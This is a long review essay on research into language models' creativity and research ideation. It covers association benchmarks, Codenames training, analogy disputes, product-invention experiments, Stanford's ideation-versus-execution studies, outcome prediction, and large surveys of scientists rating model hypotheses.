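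Some of the repetition comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In a comparison of five models before and after that training, the average score on the creativity test rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

A simple program can also score well on the test without being creative. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds whichever noun is farthest, on average, from those already on the list. It scored 94.1, higher than any of the models. A model might have learned a similar procedure. A model's high score could therefore come from a memorised list, such a procedure, or a general ability to reach distant concepts, and only the last should help with other work.

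Psychologists' tests often rely on human limitations in this way. For instance, repeating a long string of digits tests a person's working memory, but it would be a pointless test of a computer's. Even for people, the evidence that the Divergent Association Task measures creativity is fairly weak. Its scores correlate between 0.32 and 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Test, and those correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports of their creative achievements.

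### Two attempted repairs

The program's success suggests that the Divergent Association Task is flawed because it rewards distance alone. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) introduced a conditional version in which the ten words must differ from one another but all relate to a cue. For "rock", a model might answer "guitar", "geology" and "cradle". The distances between the words count only if the words are, on average, closer to the cue than random nouns are.

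In Schapiro and colleagues' results, however, scores on this test did not correlate significantly with any of the seven benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-5.4. This is probably because a model that has passed the relevance check can still raise its score by giving words further from the cue, and weaker models do this more. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* describes the same pattern, with basic models giving more varied but less relevant words and advanced models balancing variety and relevance. When scored separately, relevance to the cue predicted creative writing and KOMBINE scores much better than variety did, though mostly because stronger models stay closer to the cue.

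*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) uses association chains instead. Its test, PACE, gives the model a seed word and asks for three chains of 20 words, in which each word is an association to the one before it. A chain might run from "rock" through "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand", "hourglass" and "time" to "clock". A program calculates each new word's average distance from all the earlier words in the chain, then averages these numbers over the chain. A model that stays on the same topic scores low, but it can't simply list unrelated words, because the instructions require each step to be an association.

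Qiu and Hu ran the test with 110 seed words on 30 models and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with public votes on creative writing. They also compared models with people who had made similar chains in an earlier study. Leading models of early 2025 scored about the same as a representative group of American adults, but professional actors scored higher. Models were more consistent than people, with scores from 0.69 to 0.83 compared with 0.35 to 0.85. People also used more kinds of link, including links between words that only sound alike.

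Of the four tests, only PACE has a significant plain correlation with research ideas. Its specificity for research ideas was 0.28, which is not significant with so few models.

### Training models on a word game

One could test more directly whether association underlies creativity by training a model to associate and seeing what else improves. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* using Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a single clue that should lead a teammate to certain words on the board and away from the others. For example, the player might say "platform" for "chair", "altar" and "stage".

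The researchers trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,680 positions from a simplified version of the game. The models practised both giving clues and guessing. For each attempt, the reward was

(share of target words guessed) − (share of other words guessed) − (share of guesses that were not on the board)

If a board has four targets and four other words, and a clue leads the guesser to three targets and one other word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Nobody has to judge whether a clue is creative.

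The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but most of the gains were tiny. Its accuracy on the Remote Associates Test rose from 34.3 to 35.1 percent, and its score for a long piece of creative writing rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. It got worse at NYT Connections, a puzzle about sorting words into themed groups, even though the puzzle resembles the game it trained on. It also solved four fewer of 30 competition mathematics problems.

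The two smaller models mostly changed in the opposite direction. The smallest solved four more of the same 30 problems, while the share of distinct words in its Divergent Association Task answers halved.

This is weak evidence that association is a general skill that transfers. Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison group in the same way on a task without association, so the gains may come from practice at reasoning in general. Many of the associations in training were also rather close. To make the boards, the researchers chose topics such as "ocean" and collected words that go with them, such as "tide", "wave" and "salt", so a model could do well without connecting two distant ideas.

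### The dispute over analogy

Word tests check whether two concepts are far apart, or whether one word fits three others. They don't show whether a model can make a structural analogy, such as the one between an atom and the solar system. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether models can make such analogies.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tested. In one type, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the task is to change *ijkl* in the same way, which gives *ijkm*. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell altered the problems, for example by shuffling the alphabet. If *r* comes after *l* in the new order, the answer becomes *ijkr*. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had relied on familiarity with the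 normal alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also required counting along an unfamiliar list, which models of the time did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

All of these models are now obsolete, and the problems had known answers. For research, it matters more whether a model can make an analogy that nobody has given it. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) first reported a small artificial experiment. Its 2026 revision centers on the KOMBINE benchmark, which gives models random pairs of well-known concepts from Wikidata, a public database. The benchmark covers 35 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

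KOMBINE has three tasks. In *association*, the model must link two given concepts by a chain of true statements. In *analogy*, it must write a chain of true statements about each concept, with matching relations in the two chains, and then use the match to invent something. Given democracy and banking, one model invented a "legitimacy stress test", presumably modeled on the stress tests that regulators set for banks. In *blending*, the model must find an abstract description that fits both concepts and invent something that combines them.

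The researchers also gave the tasks to 75 people recruited online. The figures are the percentage of valid answers:

| Task | People | Average of 35 models |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1 | 59.0 |
| Analogy | 32.9 | 53.4 |
| Blending | 12.8 | 43.4 |

Models clearly do better than these people at making original analogies. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who were members of the public rather than scientists and had every skipped question counted as a failure. A panel of three AI judges marked the answers, and when all three agreed, people agreed with them 75 percent of the time.

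The models still failed almost half the time on analogy and more often on blending. Asked to blend photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 described a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from the gas exchange of living things. This describes bread well but not photosynthesis. When a model did find a description that fit both concepts, it went on to invent something coherent 97 percent of the time. The difficulty was relating the two ideas, even though the task supplied them.

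KOMBINE doesn't repeat the shuffled-alphabet problems, so it can't show whether current models would still struggle with them. But Lewis and Mitchell's main objection was that models could succeed by remembering analogies from training, and KOMBINE makes this hard by using random pairs with no known connection.

### Borrowing from a supplied source

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment in March 2026 that nearly separates finding a distant idea from using one. They asked 140 people and seven models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to invent new features for ten everyday products such as a backpack, a car and a desk.

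In the *cross-domain* condition, each product came with a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus, an octopus or a symphony orchestra. Participants had to name a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. In the *user-need* condition, they had to name something that users of the product lacked and propose a solution, without being given a source.

This produced 2,800 ideas, half from people and half from models. The researchers had o3 remove any mention of the source and rewrite each idea as a product description of one or two sentences, so that style and length wouldn't reveal who had written it. About 1,000 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment, with around ten ratings per idea.

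People's average originality rose from 2.57 without a supplied source to 2.93 with one. Models' ideas were more original than people's with or without a source, and o3 scored 3.83 with one, but on average the source did not help models.

Both people and models came up with more original ideas when the product and source were further apart, which Liu and colleagues measured by comparing the text of the two Wikipedia articles. "Sneakers" and "sofa" mostly led to cushioned shoes. For the more distant pair "car" and "octopus", a person suggested a car with tentacles, and o3 suggested a car with suction pads that could park itself on a steep wall.

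People benefited from almost any source. For the models as a group, close sources made ideas less original than no source did. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained nothing over all pairs combined, but they gained 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 on the most distant tenth.

People and models also borrowed different features of the object they were given as inspiration. Given a pickle as inspiration for a car, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Given a cactus as inspiration for a backpack, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested spines that collect drinking water from the air. Liu and colleagues scored all 1,400 cross-domain ideas from 1 (a purely surface likeness) to 5 (a purely structural one), and the models' ideas clustered near the structural end.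 One researcher did all of this scoring, so it is less reliable than the ratings.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person, the ideas became shorter but stayed mostly structural. When told to answer like an artist attentive to appearances, the models produced ideas based on looks, such as pickle-green cars. Lack of knowledge may explain more of the difference, since a model has some of an expert's knowledge in every field. In an earlier study that Liu and colleagues describe, novices asked to compare a floating balloon with something else tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists named cases with the same mechanism, such as warm water rising through a cold sea.

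Finding a distant source seems to be a bottleneck for people, since being given an arbitrary one helped them. It seems to matter less for models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models already reach moderately distant concepts unprompted, so a supplied source helps only if it is very remote. But the best models gained most from a source, when they should have gained least if breadth of knowledge were the only factor. They are probably also better at using a remote idea once they have it.

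This result only partly applies to research. Almost any source can be used to come up with a new feature for a backpack, but very few substances would have helped with Raynaud's.

### Novelty against usefulness

In the product experiment, more original ideas tended to be less feasible (a correlation of −0.74) but hardly less useful (−0.08). The trade-off between originality and feasibility makes it harder to select ideas.

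The most original human ideas were an exception. Under the cross-domain condition, the top tenth were about as original as the top tenth from models but scored 0.81 points lower on usefulness. One of them, a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Borrowing a source's structure rather than its appearance seems to protect an idea's usefulness, because a mechanism usually performs a function.

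Other experiments found a stronger conflict between originality and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights to make its answers more varied. Without the adjustment, the originality and usefulness of answers to the Alternate Uses Test had a correlation of −0.49. The adjustment made answers more original but less useful. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15 percent, but this could easily be chance, so the method may have done little more than trade usefulness for originality.

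The first version of *Combinatorial Creativity* studied the same conflict in an artificial world where the researchers could measure everything exactly. They built a network of concepts joined by lettered links and trained models on the individual links. They then asked for a path from one concept to another that used certain letters and avoided others. The novelty of a path *P* was

*N*(*P*) = α<sub>*h*</sub>*h* + α<sub>*r*</sub>*S*(*P*)

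where *h* is the number of steps, *S*(*P*) is the average surprisal of the letters (higher for rare ones), and the two α's set how much each part counts. Usefulness was zero if the path broke any rule, and otherwise it grew with the number of rules. The creativity score multiplied novelty by usefulness, so an original path that broke a rule scored nothing.

Larger models scored better, but at every size, more novel answers were still less useful. As the number of rules grew, models failed mainly by breaking them. Accumulating errors may explain some of these failures. If each step of a path has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a three-step path has an 86 percent chance of being sound, and a ten-step path only 60 percent. Long chains of reasoning between real fields would have the same problem unless the model could check each step.

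Schapiro and colleagues took the result as a reason to doubt the long-term creative potential of models in their current form. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models tested were small and had to answer from memory. *CreativeBench* (2026) tests much larger models on problems whose solutions must work. It found that larger models were better at combining ideas but no better at departing from familiar kinds of solution. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60 percent of the problems on the first attempt.

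Different models also tend to combine ideas in similar ways. In KOMBINE, a fifth of the concepts that models invented shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair of ideas. Given opera and documentary film, for example, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archive footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Asking several models for ideas may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

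Although more original answers tend to be less useful, the correlation is −0.49, so originality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness. Some very original answers will therefore also be useful, but someone has to pick them out.

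## Stanford's comparison of model and expert research ideas, before and after execution

Two linked studies at Stanford University tested how well experts can pick out good research ideas by reading them. In the first, experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In the second, researchers carried out some of the same ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

### Matching a model against experts

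For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write up one idea each within ten days. Each received $300 and a chance at one of five $1,000 bonuses. They spent an average of five and a half hours on the task.

Every idea had to be about prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives without retraining it. Prompting projects need little computing power, so other people could carry out the ideas later. The writers chose from seven topics, including reducing bias, writing code and getting facts right.

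For each topic that a researcher chose, the model produced an idea on the same topic, because reviewers might otherwise have compared topics instead of ideas. The people and the model also followed the same template, which asked for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten model ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. One of the researchers running the study checked that the rewriting had kept the content of every human idea.

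The rival was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, it worked in four steps:

1. It searched for up to 120 papers and kept the most relevant ones.
2. It generated 4,000 short ideas, with a few of the papers in the prompt each time.
3. It discarded any idea whose text was too close to an earlier one (a cosine similarity above 0.8).
4. It compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds and submitted those that won most often.

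Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after the third step. About 95 percent were near-duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The share of new ideas also kept falling as the agent generated more, so a bigger budget would have added few new ones.

The researchers had tested the ranking method on past submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, the model picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. They didn't fully trust it, so one of them also chose a second set of 49 of the agent's ideas by hand. Only 17 of these were among the model's picks.

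### The ratings before anyone tried the ideas

A group of 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. Some had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| Score | Expert ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
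| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance. On the overall score, the ideas that the model ranked highest did about as well as the experts' ideas, and the model ideas picked by hand did better than the experts' ideas in two of the three analyses.

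The reviewers' written comments were less favorable to the model. They complained that its ideas were vague about how to implement a step, used unsuitable datasets, or left out an obvious method to compare against. They described the experts' ideas as more practical and closer to existing work. But the overall score correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10), compared with 0.85 for excitement and 0.73 for novelty.

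Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to sort ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed with the sorting 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9 percent for ICLR submissions on language models, which include results. The best model judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3 percent of the time.

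### A hundred hours on each idea

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without being told its source. Nineteen got an idea from an expert and 24 got one from the model. The researchers had three months, worked 103 hours on average, and each submitted their code and a four-page paper.

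They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method itself. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The scores before and after were:

| Score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
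| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the model's ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure. The experts' ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and changed little on the other three measures. The drop was significantly larger for the model's ideas on all four measures.

Most of what the reviewers noticed in the second round could not have been seen in a proposal. In the first round, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be, but now they could see whether it had worked. One reviewer wrote that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", an idea from a model, "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Reviewers also found missing comparisons, metrics that nobody else in the area used, methods that needed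 a lot of computing power, and results with no explanation of why the method behaved as it did.

Some of the model ideas were impractical to carry out as written. One called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six proposed having people, such as native speakers of several languages, judge the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. This change may have unfairly lowered the ideas' scores, since one reviewer had been excited by that part of a proposal. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the average drop for the rest was slightly larger.

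The study shows that the model's ideas lost their lead after execution, but not whether the experts' ideas ended up better. The experts' ideas scored higher on every measure, and if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, the differences in excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score are significant. But each project received four or five reviews, so the reviews aren't independent. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

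On the review form, an overall score of 4 meant rejection by a major conference, and a 6 meant just good enough to accept. The average project would have been rejected whether its idea came from a model or an expert, although several participants later turned their projects into papers.

The first round of scores also barely predicted the second. For overall quality, the correlation between an idea's two scores was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts'. For excitement, the correlation for the model's ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas that could be chance.

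### How much the two studies can show

The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average the experts ranked their submission in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared the model's ideas with fairly ordinary expert ideas. Research depends much more on people's best ideas, which the experts may have kept for themselves.

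The agent, by contrast, submitted the most impressive of about 200 ideas on each topic, as judged by a model reading proposals. Like the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop, this filter may have favoured ideas that only looked good, so the filter may explain some of the later drop, rather than the model's ability to come up with ideas.

Luck may also have made the drop look larger. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of model ideas each averaged about 5.5. The 19 expert ideas that people carried out had averaged 4.83, a little below the 5.10 average for all expert ideas. Measured from the full averages, the model's ideas lost about 1.4 points of effectiveness and the experts' lost about 0.3, so the difference between the two drops is about 1.1 points instead of 1.8. The difference for novelty hardly changes.

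The sample was large enough to detect a drop of that size but too small to establish which group's projects were better. If the projects' overall scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as the original ideas' scores did, a study would need about 70 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the 0.56 points observed. At 103 hours per project, that would take over 14,000 hours of skilled work, compared with about 4,400 in this study.

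Both studies also depend on a model that is now more than two years old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. There is some evidence that the weakness persists. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals from six newer models trailed human papers by 11 points in overall rating. On execution, they trailed by 8 points when they matched an idea in the human papers and by 15 when they didn't. This comparison is tougher than the Stanford one because published papers have already been heavily selected. But the pattern is similar, in that the ideas furthest from what people had done were the weakest in execution.

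### Novelty without much distance

Neither study measured how far apart the combined ideas were, so a high novelty score could mean a remote association or just a combination that nobody had bothered to try. The ideas were also limited to prompting, which left little room for tools from other fields.

Some titles of the model's ideas, such as "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" and "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation", suggest remote associations because they borrow words from astronomy and physics. It is less clear that the ideas borrow anything else. One reviewer of a model idea asked how to do the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation". If the analogy were structural, astronomy would have supplied the answer. The analogy looks superficial, although a few titles can't show how common this problem was.

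The drop in novelty scores after execution is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change which papers already exist. One possible reason is that an idea with an unfamiliar name stops looking new once somebody has written the actual prompts and they resemble widely used ones. Another is that disappointed reviewers marked everything down. Changes in the novelty score correlated with changes in the overall score at 0.81, which fits either explanation. Both groups finished just below 5, the score on the form for ideas with only very incremental differences from earlier work.

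These results concern novelty as rated by reviewers. In the first study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers that made an idea less new, but nobody systematically searched for earlier versions of every idea. The two studies are therefore weak evidence on whether models can make remote associations. They are much better evidence about selecting ideas, because experts who read the proposals could hardly tell which ones would succeed.

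### Predicting which idea will work

A model might do better at this than the experts did. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method won on most of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

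The trained system was right 77 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 without the extra training about 52 percent. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted only answers that were right both times. Independent guesses would be right both times only a quarter of the time, so the untrained models may have done slightly better than guessing, though the researchers describe them as no better. Training the model to write out its reasoning first didn't help, probably because the reasoning it learned from was its own and wasn't very good.

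Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the harder NLP pairs to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is quite uncertain.

The most relevant test used 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford project, about half from the agent and the rest from experts. The ideas and their results weren't online, so the system couldn't have seen them in training. For each idea, it predicted whether the new method would beat the standard one. Excluding ties, it got 21 of 33 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. If most of the new methods failed, always predicting failure might have scored higher.

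Later work confirmed that models can learn this skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on a similar task. It chose the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without this training.

Current models can do something similar without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. One change was to add a second predictor and average its answers with those of the first. Five models then predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82 percent of the time, and its predictions had an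 *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.49 with the results, meaning they shared about half their variation. All five underestimated the large effects.

*R*<sup>2</sup> indicates how useful such predictions are for choosing among many ideas. If the predictions and the results both follow bell curves, then

expected gain from the top-ranked idea = √*R*<sup>2</sup> × expected gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. The reason is that √*R*<sup>2</sup> is the correlation between prediction and result. With a correlation of 0.7, an idea predicted to be two standard deviations above average will turn out, on average, to be 1.4 above. Choosing by Claude Opus 5.5's predictions would therefore capture about 70 percent of the possible gain. By the same formula, choosing among the 24 model ideas by the Stanford reviewers' effectiveness scores, which had a correlation of 0.17 with the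 later ones, would capture about 17 percent.

The comparison favors the newer model. A competition score is much more precise than a reviewer's opinion, so it is easier to predict. Bansal and colleagues also asked that half of the changes lower performance, and separating good changes from bad ones is probably easier than ranking changes that are all meant to help. Most importantly, these were ordinary engineering changes, the kind models have read about many times. A remote association has few close precedents, so a predictor that learns from past results has fewer relevant examples to learn from.

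### Letting experiments choose

When an experiment takes few enough resources, researchers can run it instead of predicting its result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it on graphics processors and returns a score. They used it on two problems. The first was to improve GRPO, a common method of training a model by rewarding its better answers, so that a small model would solve more mathematics problems. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible.

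They first tried evolutionary search, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. A model proposes 50 or 80 ideas and the system runs them all. In the next round, half of the new ideas are variants that combine the strengths of earlier successes. For the other half, the system gives the model a random sample of earlier ideas and prompts it to propose something different. Later rounds contain more variants.

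Within ten rounds, the search had improved both results a lot:

| | Starting point | Search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course that had assigned the same problem. The human training time came from a public leaderboard, where people's methods still trained more than nine times as fast as the search's.

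Most of the ideas were poor. On the mathematics problem, the average new algorithm from each of the three models scored between 44.5 and 46.5 percent, slightly worse than changing nothing. The search succeeded because it could run hundreds of ideas and build on the few that worked. In one comparison, it also clearly beat generating the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best, so the benefit of feedback went beyond selecting good ideas. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

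The best mathematics result came in the second round, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed two parts of the standard method and then carefully tuned the settings. The best training time came from combining several changes to the network with an average of its recent versions. Neither of these winning ideas was a remote association. Some other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which suggests that the models were working near the edge of the field but not far outside it.

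Si and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which used the scores to update the weights of the model generating the ideas. They used Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, and gave an idea a score of zero if its code failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round didn't improve.

The model had learned to favor simple ideas that were less likely to fail. On the training-time problem, 51 of its first 128 ideas were variants of two simple changes, either swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's signals for another or averaging recent versions of the network. By round 68, 119 of 128 were. The model also spent less and less time thinking before it answered. Ideas that followed long thinking tended to be more complicated, and their code failed more often.

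A made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 0.7 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Bold ideas then average 0.07, so training that rewards the average score will remove them. But a batch of 128 bold ideas would almost certainly include one that scores 0.7, and a researcher needs only one. Remote associations probably resemble the bold ideas, since most are worthless and a few are very good, so this kind of training would tend to remove them even if the model could produce them.

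The researchers tried rewarding longer thinking, penalising ideas that resembled earlier ones, and showing the model its past results. None clearly helped in early tests, so the researchers dropped all three.

A good idea can also fail in an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same problem, which is close to a method that other researchers had just published. When the system ran one version of it, the score fell from 48.0 to 19.2 percent. The idea may have been wrong for this problem, or the details may have been badly chosen, and we can't tell which from a single score. A human researcher who believed in the idea would probably have tried again.

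## How scientists in many fields rate model ideas, and how narrow the ideas are

The Stanford studies covered only prompting, a small part of one field. Larger studies published in 2026 cover fields from medicine to social science. In most of them nobody carried out the ideas, so they can't show which ones work, but they do show which ideas scientists would like to pursue and whether models keep producing the same kind of idea.

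### Ratings from people who know the problem

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate model ideas about problems the scientists had recently worked on. The study started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). About 68 percent were in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry.

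For each preprint, the model o3-mini extracted background facts, the puzzle the paper addressed, and the authors' hypothesis. In one example, the background describes lenders that make small loans to groups and hold every member responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than similar people repay individual loans. The authors' hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone.

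Each author then received five of the models' hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Authors scored each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those (about 5% of all invited) supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. These raters resembled the other invited scientists in age, output, citations and past use of AI, though people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

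Average scores were near the middle of the scale in every field. It is hard to say whether that is good, because the scientists rated no human ideas for comparison. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, are also old now.

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked the looser question of how interesting an idea is. Their system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to propose joint projects for pairs of research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large research organization. One member of each pair rated the project from 1 to 5 without knowing who the other was. A high rating meant the idea deserved more thought, but didn't commit anyone to pursuing it.

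The 110 leaders rated more than 4,400 ideas. The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, but 24.9 percent of the ideas got a 4 or 5. On average, each leader read about 40 ideas and found about ten of them interesting, which seems worth an hour or two of reading.

People may do no better than models at this task. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), a summary written when the study appeared in a journal in November, describes a small comparison with 148 ideas that seven PhD students wrote for six physics group leaders. Of the model ideas, 29.1 percent were rated 4 or 5, compared with 25.0 percent of the student ideas, a difference too small to show that either group did better. The students could use only the supplied material, while the models could also use what they had learned in training.

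### Supplying the pair to connect

In the SciMuse study, Gu and Krenn also tested whether it helps to choose the two concepts for the model, as a program might have chosen blood viscosity and fish oil for Swanson. They built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts from 58 million papers, linking any two that appear in the same title or abstract. They then trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would attract at least ten citations within three years if somebody connected them.

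Some prompts contained a pair with high predicted citations, some contained a random pair, and some contained only the titles of the two leaders' recent papers. Prompts with pairs from the network produced ideas no more interesting than prompts with only the titles. Pairs with high predicted citations did slightly worse than random pairs, although this could be chance.

This result agrees with the product experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which giving models a source of inspiration didn't help on average. The titles already gave GPT-4 two bodies of work to connect, so a more specific suggestion may have added little. The result also suggests that predicted citations are a poor guide to which pairs an expert will want connected.

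### What the raters rewarded

Each scientist in the larger study rated several ideas, so Bao and colleagues could separate a scientist's preferences among ideas from how generously that scientist rated overall. When scientists rated an idea one point more probable than they usually did, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. An extra point for novelty added only 0.12, about the same as an extra point for feasibility. Probability mattered a little more in biology and medicine, where failed experiments tend to be expensive.

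Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled the hypothesis in their own paper. When the cosine similarity between the two rose by 0.1, willingness to adopt the idea rose by about 0.13 points, after allowing for rated quality. They rated the more similar ideas as more probable and more feasible, but less novel.

Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, but some of it may not be, because the scientists had usually tested their own hypothesis before posting the paper. If the data supported it, they knew that an idea close to it was probably right. Either way, remote associations are at a disadvantage in these ratings. An idea that explained loan repayment with a mechanism from immunology, for example, would lose points for being unfamiliar and improbable, and gain few for being novel.

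Differences between fields were small. The table shows them in points on the nine-point scale, adjusted for rated quality. The last column comes from a separate analysis in which the effect of seniority could vary by field.

| Field | Willingness to adopt, compared with social science | Difference between the most-cited and least-cited scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0 | −0.51 |
| Biology | +0.12 | −0.06 |
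| Chemistry | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | +0.23 | −0.12 |

Senior social scientists account for most of the pattern. The fields did not differ significantly among the least-cited scientists. Highly cited scientists rated the quality of the ideas about the same as everyone else but were less willing to adopt them, possibly because they had enough ideas of their own.

Social scientists rated the models' ideas as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in the other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do poorly where several interpretations compete, because there is no consensus to imitate.

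Existing automated evaluators predicted all these ratings poorly. Three models scored the ideas on the same scale, but their scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, including novelty. The models scored nearly every idea slightly above the middle, even when the prompt encouraged them to use extreme scores.

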